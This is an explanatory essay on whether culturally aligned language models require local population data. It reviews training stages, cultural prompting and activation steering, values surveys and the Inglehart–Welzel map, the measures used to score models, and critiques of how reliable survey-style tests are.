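# Local population data as a precondition for culturally aligned language models

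## How language models are trained and how culture is studied

Cultural alignment is how closely a language model's answers and behavior match the judgments of a given population on matters where cultures differ, such as what grown children owe their parents. A language model is a program that produces text after training on a very large collection of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Many researchers argue that a model cannot be culturally aligned without local population data, meaning text, survey answers, judgments or accounts from members of the population concerned. Others reply that models have already absorbed much of the knowledge from the web, and that people only need to ask for it well. To follow the dispute, readers need some idea of how data gets into a model and how social scientists measure culture.

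### Where data enters a model

The Olmo 3 models are a convenient example of how language models are trained because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes its training data. Most large developers keep theirs secret. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage of the training and the data used.

The first and by far the largest stage is pretraining. The model processes up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, scientific papers and similar sources. It repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve the prediction. The model learns grammar this way, along with whatever the text contains about how people marry, mourn or greet each other. A shorter stage of 100 billion tokens follows,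 with material chosen to strengthen mathematics, programming and question answering. Together, these stages took about 47 days for the larger model, and the remaining training, called post-training, took about nine.

Post-training has three main parts. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a test of methods for identifying a model's training texts, defines them concisely. In instruction tuning (also "supervised fine-tuning"), the model still predicts the next token, but it trains on pairs of a request and a good response, so it learns to answer requests. Preference tuning uses pairs of responses to the same request, with one marked as better. The older method trains a second model to predict which response people would prefer, then rewards the language model for scoring well with it. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the second model and raises the probability of the chosen response relative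 to the rejected one. Reasoning training, the latest addition, rewards the model when its answer passes a fixed check, such as whether the solution to an equation is correct.

The common view is that a model gets its knowledge mainly in pretraining, while the later stages govern how it retrieves that knowledge and which preferences it shows. Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025) take this view as a premise in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way* and ran no experiment to test it.

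In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested how post-training shapes a model's preferences. They saved copies of Llama and Qwen models at intervals during post-training and asked each copy 550 questions on contested topics such as immigration and abortion. Another model then classified every answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Instruction tuning changed the answers most, and it did so quickly. On immigration, one small Llama model became much more neutral after training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and most of the change came in the first tenth of the run. The same model became more supportive after training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written exercises. Neither dataset was assembled to teach values, but their responses already contained these stances, with 72% neutral in WildChat and 67% supportive in Alpaca.

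Preference tuning on two popular datasets had much less effect. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the data, because the chosen and rejected responses mostly differed in style and length and took much the same stance. Still, one of the three algorithms they tried raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 percentage points. They then built a new dataset in which the two responses in each pair disagreed on the issue. With this dataset, direct preference optimization moved the model strongly when the training favoured a stance it already leaned towards, and partway when it favoured the opposite stance. An older algorithm that penalises departures from the starting model hardly moved it.

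The share of the data that each group supplies also matters. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They trained models on mixtures in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. On questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the imbalance. If 70% of the examples came from one group, the model sided with that group on more than 70% of the questions. Models that reasoned before answering stayed closer to the mixture. A second round of instruction tuning on balanced data could remove a model's existing lean, whereas preference tuning on the same data barely changed it. The study used small models and two-sided American disagreements, so it is unclear how far the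 result applies to national cultures. If it does apply, a population that contributes a tenth of the opinions in post-training would get less than a tenth of the influence.

Reasoning training appears to have the least to do with culture. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) sorted the contents of several public training sets by topic and found that about 89% of the examples in OpenThoughts, a widely used reasoning set, were mathematics. They worry that heavy training on such material may make a model lose some of what it learned earlier about cultures. This is plausible, but counting topics cannot show that it happens.

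### Prompting and steering

Two methods can change what a trained model writes without changing its weights. One is prompting, which means putting instructions or context into the text the model receives. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) told models to answer as an average human being born and living in a named country, a technique they call cultural prompting. A user can also write the question in the country's main language, or include a few real survey results from the country as examples. Anyone who can type can do this, but the effect lasts only as long as the instruction remains in the conversation.

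Steering works on the inside of the model. As a model writes, each of its layers passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next. A researcher who knows which pattern in those numbers goes with, say, Thailand can add more of that pattern while the model is writing. Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, find the pattern as follows. They run short statements about 22 countries through the model. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into features which people can often interpret, turns each statement into a list of active features; one such feature responds to olives and olive oil. They keep the features that best indicate which country a statement is about, average them for each country, and subtract the average of the other countries. Translated back into the model's own activations, the difference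 is a vector v, and steering consists of replacing the activations h with

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. If α is too large, the text stops being fluent.

Steering requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots do not have. It also requires some data about each culture from which to compute the vector. Khanuja and colleagues used roughly 200 statements per country, half from an existing collection and half written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

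### Values, practices and their stand-ins

The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede pictured culture as an onion, with values at the core and practices in the layers around it. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026), a study of models built for India, uses this distinction to sort its tests into values, or what people believe, and practices, or what people do. For example, whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable is a question of values, while whether a dinner guest in India may start eating with the left hand is a question of practice. A handful of people who know the local customs can usually settle a question of practice, but members of a culture disagree about values, so a model has to match the spread of their answers. A model may also do well on one kind of question and badly on the other.

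Researchers rarely observe a culture directly and instead use a proxy that is easier to record. *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of datasets and methods in this field, found that 72.8% of the papers it covered used language as the main proxy, 22.2% used a country or region, and only 5% used anything else. Language is convenient because every question typed into a chatbot is in some language, while few come with a description of the asker's beliefs or circumstances. But people who share a language can differ in culture. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a medical question in Spanish, which may come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires, who differ in their beliefs about health, their clinical norms and the care available to them.

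Countries are a convenient unit because the big surveys draw their samples and publish their results by country, but they can be an awkward fit for cultures. The 22 "countries" in the steering experiment, for example, include England, Scotland and the United Kingdom as separate entries. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) recommends treating all such measures as partial views of a culture, which seems about right. A result for "Nigeria" or "Arabic" is informative, but it averages over people who may have little in common.

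### The surveys and the cultural map

Researchers in this field use the World Values Survey more than any other instrument. It began in 1981 and has completed seven waves. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) reports that the latest wave, from 2017 to 2022, covers 66 countries and regions with more than 1,000 respondents in each. The paper also reports that the organisers translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of a country's population speaks as a first language. Respondents say, for example, how far they agree that employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce.

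The Global Attitudes Survey, run by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, focuses more on politics and current affairs. In one question, people must choose between a good democracy and a strong economy. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) combined 2,203 Pew questions with 353 from the World Values Survey into a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA. Later studies often use Pew's results from this dataset.

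The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the World Values Survey into a map. They applied factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers tend to go together, to ten of the survey's questions and found two axes. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) lists questions that contribute to each axis. The horizontal axis runs from survival values to self-expression values. People towards the survival end put security first, report less happiness, are wary of trusting others, would not sign a petition and consider homosexuality unjustifiable. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People towards the traditional end consider God very important and abortion never justifiable, want children to learn obedience and faith ahead of independence, and value national pride and respect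 for authority. One of the ten questions is whether greater respect for authority in the near future would be a good thing, a bad thing or neither.

*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that each respondent gets a score on both axes and that a country's position is the weighted average of its respondents' scores. A researcher can ask a language model the same ten questions, place it on the map and measure its distance from Jordan or Japan. However, a single point hides the differences among people within a country.

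The psychologist Shalom Schwartz started from individuals. His theory distinguishes ten basic values, including security, tradition, achievement and benevolence, and a refined version has 19. *AI Psychometrics* describes the current questionnaire, which has 57 short portraits such as "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her". Respondents rate their similarity to each person from 1 to 6. In *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, four chatbots filled in the questionnaire, and the researchers compared their profiles with those of 53,472 people in 49 nations.

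### The first findings of a Western tilt

In 2023 several groups gave such questions to language models and got similar results. *Which Humans?*, by Atari, Xue and colleagues, found that the models' performance on psychological tasks most resembled that of people in WEIRD societies (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). The resemblance declined as a population's cultural distance from those societies grew (a correlation of −0.70). Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic tested one of the company's own models and found that its answers were closest to those of respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Its answers could still differ widely from those of Americans. When asked to choose between democracy and a strong economy, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians preferred a strong economy, while the model gave that answer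 a probability of 1.35%.

Tao and colleagues placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on the cultural map among 107 countries and territories. All five leaned towards self-expression. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was closest to Finland, Andorra and the Netherlands (0.20 to 0.45 map units away) and farthest from Jordan (4.10 units).

Newer models show the same tilt. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including four Chinese models, all fell in the self-expression half. Their exact positions are less reliable, because changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. Two small Chinese models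 gave such secular answers that they fell above the top of the chart, a position that is hard to describe as Western.

The early studies could only guess at the cause. Durmus and colleagues pointed out that most of their model's pretraining text was English and that its human feedback came mainly from North Americans. Tao and colleagues listed as possible causes the English wording of their prompts, a skewed training corpus and the values of an American development team. The Chinese models are some evidence against the last explanation, though Chinese developers also train on a good deal of English text. Nobody outside OpenAI can check these explanations for the GPT models, because the company has disclosed little about its training data since GPT-3.

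## The argument that local data is a precondition

Agarwal and colleagues found in *Fluent but Foreign* that six models built for India were no closer to Indian values and practices than global models. They read the developers' technical reports to find out why. Nearly every developer had used instruction data that was either machine-translated from English or tiny compared with the Western text from pretraining. Native data, produced by members of the culture themselves, was scarce. One example was a set of 6,000 Hindi articles from the how-to site WikiHow. The researchers concluded that better cultural alignment "likely depends on access to high-quality data from local populations".

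*Fluent but Foreign* presents the need for local data as a hypothesis and does not train a model on such data to see whether its alignment improves. A direct test would train two copies of one model, one on a large body of text and judgments from Indians and the other on the same amount of other material, and compare both with Indian survey answers. The paper instead compares finished models, which differ in size and training method as well as in data. One of these, Krutrim-2, leans strongly towards American opinion even though an Indian company seems to have pretrained it from scratch. This result fits poorly with the hypothesis but need not count against it, because an Indian company can also pretrain on Western web text.

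Agarwal and colleagues also appeal to computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", which they take to mean that more data usually beats clever algorithms. Sutton's essay was mainly about computing power. Their reading also fits poorly with their proposal that universities and civil-society groups maintain small collections of local examples and norms, because a language community of 50,000 people could never write enough if the amount of data were decisive.

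### The premises

Agarwal and colleagues do not set the argument out step by step. With some help from other researchers who defend parts of it, it runs as follows:

1. A model is culturally aligned with a population to the extent that it matches that population's own judgments.
2. The data that developers now use for training contains too little of those judgments.
3. More text in the local language does not supply them.
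4. Elicitation, which means getting a model to use what it already knows through prompting or steering, cannot make up the lack.
5. Generated data, meaning training examples written by a model, cannot stand in for people, while data from people does improve alignment.
6. Researchers can gather such data in ways that the people concerned find acceptable.

The conclusion is that developers need local population data to build a culturally aligned model, and that somebody should collect it.

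The argument depends on its first premise. Someone who wants a model to follow universal moral principles, or to stay neutral on contested questions, can accept the other premises and still see no need for local data. The first premise also assumes that there is a single population to match. Madhusudan et al. (2026) compared answers to questions of cultural common sense from five regions of India and found that all five agreed on only 39.4% of the questions. On the rest, a model that gives one answer for "India" cannot match all five regions. The eight models in the study favoured the centre and the north.

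The second premise could mean that a people's judgments are missing from the training data, or that they are present but outnumbered. Sahu and colleagues' subtitle, *You Can't Align What isn't in the Data*, suggests the first, while Agarwal and colleagues write of an imbalance. If the judgments are only outnumbered, a developer might repeat the Indian text and drop some of the American text instead of collecting new data. Khanuja and colleagues argue that better elicitation may also be enough where the knowledge is latent, but that a real gap calls for new data or more training. The argument therefore holds only if the judgments are so rare that neither reweighting nor elicitation can recover them. Prompting has so far had partial success, as Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* when they compared models with Asian public opinion.

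Much of the text in a local language is itself local population data. If ordinary Hindi web pages written by Indians were enough to align a model, local data would still be a precondition, though one that is easy to meet. The conclusion would be weakened if translations from English worked equally well. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale tested models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese against the World Values Survey, and concluded that skill in a language does not by itself give a model the values of that language's speakers.

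The fifth premise claims both that data from people improves alignment and that generated data does not work as well. The argument depends on the second claim, because data from people would be unnecessary if generated data worked as well. The first claim is not needed to show that data from people is necessary, since something can be necessary without being sufficient. But the recommendation to collect this data depends on the first claim, and also on the sixth premise. If there were no acceptable way to gather the data, it would still be a precondition, and the right conclusion would be that nobody should build some of these models.

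### Three senses of "precondition"

So far, "precondition" has meant that the model must be trained on local data. People also use the word for two other needs. Developers may need local data to specify which answers the model ought to give, and they may need it to check whether the model gives those answers.

Even when developers do not need local data to train a model, they can need it to set a target and check the result. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot for Jordan and pays for a survey of 1,000 Jordanians. She tries twenty prompts on each of ten existing models and keeps the combination that comes closest to the survey. With 200 combinations to choose from, the best one will match partly by chance, so she checks it on survey questions she had set aside. The survey has not changed any model's weights, but without it she could not have chosen a combination or known whether it was any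 good.

Specifying a cultural target and checking a model against it also takes far less data than pretraining. The answers of 1,000 people to 200 questions fit in a small file, whereas pretraining uses trillions of tokens. A community too small to produce a pretraining corpus can therefore still provide enough data to set a target and test a model against it.

*Fluent but Foreign* is better evidence for these modest needs than for its own hypothesis about training. All its benchmark results depend on surveys or quizzes for which Indians had already supplied answers. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that developers test each new model both with a small group of local participants and on a representative survey. Participants can notice things that surveys don't cover. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of image generators, community members noticed American school buses in pictures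 of other countries. They also traced some images to their likely origins, such as tourist photographs and charity campaigns that present people as victims.

Using another model to check the text is cheaper but riskier. Khanuja and colleagues had two language models judge whether steered text was faithful to a culture. If the judging models have the same misconceptions as the model that wrote the text, they will judge text containing those misconceptions to be faithful.

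### A village described by outsiders

Suppose a model's training data includes everything that ethnographers, missionaries, tax officials, travel bloggers and other outsiders ever wrote about a village, but nothing by the villagers and no quotations from them. Could the model be aligned with the village?

A model trained only on outsiders' accounts of a village might do well on practices, since a careful ethnographer records who eats first and what a widow wears, but values are harder. Outsiders write that the villagers disapprove of divorce, and seldom that six in ten of them do, so the record does not show how opinion is divided. An outsider who wanted the proportions would have to ask the villagers, and their answers would then be in the training data. Outsiders also tend to record what surprises them and omit what villagers find too obvious to mention. Alignment may still be possible,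 because a capable model might infer the missing judgments from what it knows of similar villages. Whether it needs the villagers' own words in training therefore depends on how good the outsiders' record is.

The record is much less useful for specifying the target. In *Cultural Authenticity*, MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026) used survey answers from people in nine countries who described, in their own words, what they considered most important in their culture. They sorted the answers into categories and did the same with descriptions of each country by three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Buildings and other physical places made up 45% of what residents mentioned, customs 14%, and values, norms and beliefs only about 7%. The models covered the categories more evenly, as an encyclopedia would, and their errors were very highly correlated with one another (about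 0.97).

MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues call this a "tourist gaze", the sociologist John Urry's term for the outsider's attention to the exotic. The label is doubtful, because tourists come to see temples and monuments. Part of the difference also comes from the method, which recorded only whether a response mentioned a category. A long response that mentions every category once will look evenly balanced, whatever it emphasises. The residents' ranking is still informative, because a researcher who assumed that people care most about the deep values of their culture would have set the wrong target, and only the survey could have corrected it.

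A model can also write more like a cultural insider without new local data. In *InsideOut*, Wan, Chen and Chang (2025) told five models to write interviews in which a reporter talks to local people in ten countries. Another model classified the reporter as an insider or an outsider to the culture. GPT-4o's reporter was an outsider in 6.5% of the American interviews and 72.5% of those set in Papua New Guinea, where typical words included "tribes" and "ceremonial". When the models criticised and rewrote their own scripts according to a set of fairness guidelines, with no new data from Papua New Guinea, the gap between the United States and the other countries shrank by 61% on average. Only people in Papua New Guinea can say whether they would recognise themselves in the new scripts.

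### A model that matches by luck

Suppose a model trained without any data from a population happens to give that population's answers to every question. By the first premise the model is aligned, so its developers did not need local data to train it. But they could not know it was aligned unless someone asked the population.

*Fluent but Foreign* reports that Sarvam-M, an Indian model adapted from one by the French company Mistral, was farther from India on the cultural map than the Mistral model was. Agarwal and colleagues could see this only because the World Values Survey had interviewed Indians.

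Collecting more answers from a model can't replace local data. A surveyor can draw a million simulated answers and calculate a very narrow confidence interval, but the interval will surround the model's average, which may be far from the public's. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) proposes a method for deciding how many simulated answers to use so that the interval is a reliable estimate for the real population. For yes-or-no questions, that number also measures how faithfully the model simulates people. Calculating it requires some answers from real people.

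A model that agrees with a population by chance is arguably not aligned with it, because the model will not change when people change their minds. It is reasonable to require that an aligned model keep up with such changes, and to do so it needs information from the population. A prompt containing this year's survey results could supply that information, so training on local data is not necessary in principle even under this stricter definition. The case for such training has to be that the other methods work badly in practice.

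### A stronger claim and a weaker one

Some researchers go further than Agarwal and colleagues and hold that no adaptation of a Western-trained model can be enough. On this view, later training corrects a model's surface behaviour, but its first corpus continues to shape what lies underneath. Pundalik, Sawarkar and colleagues (2025) come close to this position in *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model*. They reject leaving regional representation to post-training, and they trained their own model for India from scratch. But training from scratch makes a model local only to the extent that its corpus is local. Their first 5 trillion tokens were 3.48 trillion of English and 1.52 trillion of Hindi, with some of the Hindi translated and no other Indian language included.

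Other Indian developers have adapted an existing model instead of building one from scratch. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes Evon v3.3, whose developers enlarged an existing model's vocabulary to handle Indian scripts, continued pretraining it on English and Indian-language text, and then post-trained it. They aimed for skill in Indian languages, so the model is not evidence about values, but it does show that "adaptation" covers a wide range. With enough continued pretraining, an adapted model may be trained on as much local text as one built from scratch, which makes it hard to say why it could never be as well aligned.

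Experiments on post-training also count against the stronger claim, though less than they first appear to. Instruction tuning quickly shifted the stances of the models that Bhatia and colleagues trained, though they left the study of pretraining's contribution to later work. In the mixture experiments of Liu and colleagues, a Llama model's answers could end up matching Democrats' views on almost none or almost all of the questions covered in training, and the effect carried over, more weakly, to other questions. But the American web is full of both Democratic and Republican opinions, so instruction tuning may have selected between views the models had already learned. It might do much less for a people whose views were never in the pretraining data.

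The weaker claim is that local data is useful but replaceable. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) offers a way to measure how replaceable it is. A model is worth r respondents if its predictions of a survey result are as accurate, on average, as the answers of r randomly chosen people. An estimate that combines the model with n real respondents in the best way is worth n + r. Across 961 questions from seven survey programmes, sixteen models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents each. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, a random sample of 23 people has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for a sample of 1,000. All sixteen models together were worth only 25 respondents, because they made mostly the same errors.

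Real answers helped much more. Giving the strongest model the real results of three other questions from the same survey added the equivalent of 7 respondents, and giving it half the survey added 19. The gain was largest when estimating the opinions of a subgroup, such as the supporters of one party. The strongest model was equivalent to 27 members of the group by itself and to 163 once it had the result for the whole population. A simulator can therefore replace some interviews, and it replaces the most when other people have already answered. However, these figures cover only the prediction of survey results, so a developer cannot use them to work out how much local data a model would need in training.

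## What cultural alignment means and how it is measured

Researchers use the term "cultural alignment" for at least three abilities. One is knowing facts about a culture, such as which Hindu god takes the form of a monkey. Another is matching a population's distribution of opinions, so that a model's answers about divorce split in roughly the same proportions as the population's. A third is responding appropriately in a given situation, such as when helping a user write a letter to her mother-in-law.

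A model can have one of these abilities and lack the others. Agarwal and colleagues tested the Indian model Sarvam-M on all three. It answered 79% of their quiz questions about India correctly. On scenarios about Indian etiquette that named only the country, it got 35% right, compared with 33% for guessing. Its opinions were closer to those of Americans than to those of Indians. In one scenario, a guest at a friend's house in India passes the salt with her left hand. Many Indians would find this disrespectful, but Sarvam-M consistently called it acceptable. In a writing experiment, an Indian participant chose Independence Day as a favourite festival, and the model suggested celebrating it with a barbecue, as Americans do on theirs.

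Conversely, a simple program could match Indian opinion perfectly on a set of survey questions by storing the results in a table and drawing its answers at random in the same proportions. It still could not answer a question about everyday customs, such as how to pass the salt.

Definitions of cultural alignment differ. Rystrøm and colleagues treat it as how well a model reproduces the distribution of a group's values over many topics. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, set a harder standard, that a model's responses should match the distribution of judgments within the community across a wide range of culturally sensitive situations. Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *AlignCultura*, use the term more loosely, for answers that are helpful, harmless and honest under cultural norms. In one of their examples, about whether to serve alcohol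 at all family gatherings, the preferred answer is that practices vary and that a host should consider everyone's preferences. This advice is sensible but does not represent the judgment of any particular population.

The gap between opinions and conduct matters because most tests use survey questions. Yao and colleagues collected value questionnaires from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and asked the same people about concrete situations they had rated as important and distinctive in their culture. The questionnaires only weakly predicted which values people put first in a given situation, and the order could reverse from one topic to another. People can also reach the same decision for different reasons. Two daughters may both take in an ageing father, one out of duty and the other because a care home costs too much.

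In models too, the link between stated values and responses to concrete situations is weak. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test, STONIC, which compared models' answers to a values questionnaire with how the same models completed descriptions of concrete situations. The median correlation was 0.04, or practically none. A good survey score is therefore evidence of a model's stated opinions, but little evidence of how it would write a letter to a mother-in-law.

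### Distance on the cultural map

The simplest measure of opinion is the distance between a model and a country on the Inglehart–Welzel map. If the model is at (x₁, y₁) and the country at (x₂, y₂), the distance is

d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

The same formula gives the distance between two models. Nguyen and Ahmad placed OpenAI's GPT-4o at (3.66, 0.18) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at (1.28, 0.39), so the two are 2.39 units apart. The units have no natural meaning, so Agarwal and colleagues compare distances with the one between India and the United States. If a model is farther from India than the United States is, an average American is a better guide to Indian values than the model.

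Two models can share a position on the map and still disagree on individual questions. A model can also match a country's average without resembling anyone in the country. If half of a population rates abortion 1 on a ten-point scale of how justifiable it is, and the other half rates it 10, the average is 5.5. A model that answers 5 half the time and 6 the other half matches that average, even though nobody in the population gave either answer.

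Measuring alignment by distance can also make a model that barely distinguishes between countries look better aligned than it is. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models gave different countries similar profiles, close to the middle of nearly all six cultural scales. A country whose real scores are near the middle will then look well represented, even though the model would have answered much the same for any other country. The study therefore considers a model's error for each country together with how far its answers for that country differ from the global average.

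### Comparing whole distributions

Comparing all the answers people gave, and not just their average, avoids some of these problems. Agarwal and colleagues use a similarity score that they took from Durmus and colleagues: 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. To compute it for two distributions P and Q, one first averages them into a mixture M. One then computes the entropy of all three, which measures how spread out the answers are:

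H(P) = −Σ p log p

The distance depends on how much more spread out the mixture is than the two distributions that went into it:

D(P, Q) = √( H(M) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)] )

Sim(P, Q) = 1 − D(P, Q)

Two populations that answer identically have a similarity of 1. With base-2 logarithms, two populations that never give the same answer have a similarity of 0.

From this score, Agarwal and colleagues build the Cultural Alignment Differential, or CAD:

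CAD = Sim(model, India) − Sim(model, US)

A positive CAD means that the model is closer to Indian opinion, and a negative one that it is closer to American opinion. However, a CAD of 0.1 means more on a question where the two countries nearly agree than on one where they are far apart. The normalised version, nCAD, divides by the gap between the countries:

nCAD = CAD / (1 − Sim(India, US))

One of the questions is whether military rule would be a good way of governing the country. Agarwal and colleagues give these answers, with Sarvam-M as the model:

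| Answer | India | United States | Sarvam-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 19% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Very bad | 17% | 63% | 98% |
| Somewhat bad | 11% | 19% | 1% |
| Somewhat good | 23% | 13% | under 1% |
| Very good | 30% | 4% | under 1% |

To work with these rounded figures, count the American refusals as 1% and divide the model's last 1% evenly among its three smallest answers. The mixture of India and the United States is then 10%, 40%, 15%, 18% and 17%. In base 2, its entropy is 2.15, compared with 2.25 for India and 1.51 for the United States. The distance between the countries is √(2.15 − 1.88), or about 0.522, so their similarity is 0.478. The same steps give the model a similarity of 0.232 to India and 0.589 to the United States. Hence

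CAD = 0.232 − 0.589 = −0.357

nCAD = −0.357 / 0.522 = −0.68

On this question, the model leans about two-thirds of the way towards the United States. The result does not depend much on the Indians who refused to answer, since leaving out all refusals gives −0.71. It also does not depend on the base of the logarithm, because changing the base multiplies all three distances by the same factor, which cancels out in the division. CAD does depend on the base, and would be −0.30 instead of −0.36 with natural logarithms.

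nCAD always lies between −1 and +1, and it reaches −1 when a model answers exactly as Americans do. But it measures which of the two countries a model is closer to, and not whether the model is close to either. Imagine a model that always answers that military rule is very good. Its nCAD would be +0.45, a strong Indian lean, although 70% of Indians did not give that answer and its similarity to India would be only 0.30. The average score also comes from a selected set of 94 questions on which Indians and Americans differ substantially. It therefore contains no information about questions on which the two countries agree, or about whether the model is closer still to France.

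Sarvam-M's 98% is the probability that the model assigns to the answer "very bad", averaged over different orders of the options. Treating this probability as the share of a population is a choice. A person who thinks that military rule is very bad will say so every time, and we wouldn't expect her answers to vary as much as the Indian electorate's. The comparison makes sense if the model is meant to represent a population, but much less sense if it is meant to act as one adviser.

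Even a model that matches a population on each question may not resemble its members, because people's opinions are correlated. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society is also more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) tested whether models reproduce these correlations. He treated each conversation with a model as one respondent and compared the correlations between answers with those in the World Values Survey. In its best set-up, a small Mistral model was about as close to average American answers as Western countries are to one another. However, its pattern of correlations differed from the American one by 1.62 on his scale, while the human populations he compared differed from one another by 0.64 to 0.95. The model's answers were more strongly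 correlated than real Americans' answers are.

### What people consider important

The measures so far compare opinions on questions that a researcher has chosen. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues at Google instead compare residents' descriptions with a model's to test whether the model stresses what members of a culture find important. A country's importance vector consists of the shares of residents' answers that fall into each of eleven categories, such as cuisine, religious rituals and communication. For the model's vector, the researchers count the categories in 425 responses, five to each of 85 differently worded prompts about the country. They then compare the two vectors by correlation and two other standard measures.

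The importance vectors differ a good deal between countries. Cuisine made up 14% of what French residents mentioned and 1% of what Indian residents did. Religious rituals made up 10% in India and less than 1% in South Korea, where communication made up 14%. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku matched residents' priorities less well in countries culturally farther from the United States. Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no clear trend of this kind and did best in six of the nine countries.

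Gemini's lead deserves some caution, because Gemini models also wrote the prompts and sorted both the residents' answers and the models' responses into categories. Also, residents said what mattered most in their own culture, while the models answered ordinary requests, including travel questions. A model that spends more words on food than residents would may only be answering the question. Still, the measure captures something that an opinion survey misses, because a model could reproduce every Korean opinion in the World Values Survey and yet, when describing Korea, emphasize things that matter little to Koreans.

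### How far to trust survey-style tests

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, the best-known critique of survey-style tests, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 opinion questions to five leading models of the time and changed only the presentation. They listed the options from "very important" to "not at all important" or in reverse, and required the model to reply with either a number or the words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answers of the 15 countries in the data had a standard deviation of 0.114, and the changes in presentation often shifted a model's answers by more than that.

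Khan and colleagues also showed that adding a single response option can change a result. Earlier researchers had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues asked the model to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale, which forced it to favour one side, and found a similar ranking. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison and the ranking disappeared.

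They also tested whether alignment on a few cultural dimensions predicts alignment on the rest. They grouped countries by one or two of Hofstede's six dimensions and checked whether the groups resembled those from all six. The match was little better than chance for both human survey data and the models' answers, so the result reflects how cultures vary more than a flaw in the models. A developer who has tested a model on family life therefore should not assume that it will do well on religion.

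Nguyen and Ahmad tried to measure the noise. They asked each model every question with 30 versions of the instructions and, separately, ten times with identical wording. They added the spreads of these two sets of answers and divided the sum by the spread of the different models' average answers. The ratio was above 1 for 42% of model-question pairs, meaning the noise was larger than the typical difference between models. On a question about homosexuality, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer differed from its first in 25 of 29 rewordings of the instructions, though its answers varied by only about one point on a ten-point scale.

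These ratios compare noise with the differences between models, not with the differences between models and countries. If twelve models all give nearly the same secular answer, the ratio will be high even when the noise is small. The survey results then can't be used to distinguish the models from one another, but they may still show that all of the models differ from Jordan. This would explain why Nguyen and Ahmad again found the tilt towards self-expression even though they doubted every model's exact position. A change of tone moved one model by 2.4 units, which is about the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

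Refusals are harder to fix than noise. Meta's Llama 3.1 refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 versions of the instructions, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused the question on national pride. These questions distinguish cultures best, but they are also the ones safety training is most likely to make models avoid. Rewording them does not necessarily help. Nguyen and Ahmad tried asking about "the role of God" to get around a refusal, but returned to the survey's own wording after the models' answers became less stable.

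One defense of survey-style tests is that some of the noise is easy to average out. Didenko and colleagues review research on option order, including a test in which one Llama model chose option A 35% of the time and option D 16% of the time on questions where each letter was correct equally often. Asking the question in every order and averaging the answers largely removes this bias, though telling the model that the options are in random order does not. Agarwal and colleagues averaged over up to 24 orders per question. Libovický recommends letting the model reason before it answers, sampling dozens of answers, and reporting several measures. Always taking the model's most probable output, as many studies do, can be very misleading. By this method, the Mistral model that had seemed close to Americans came out nearly three times as far from them as Germans are from Iranians.

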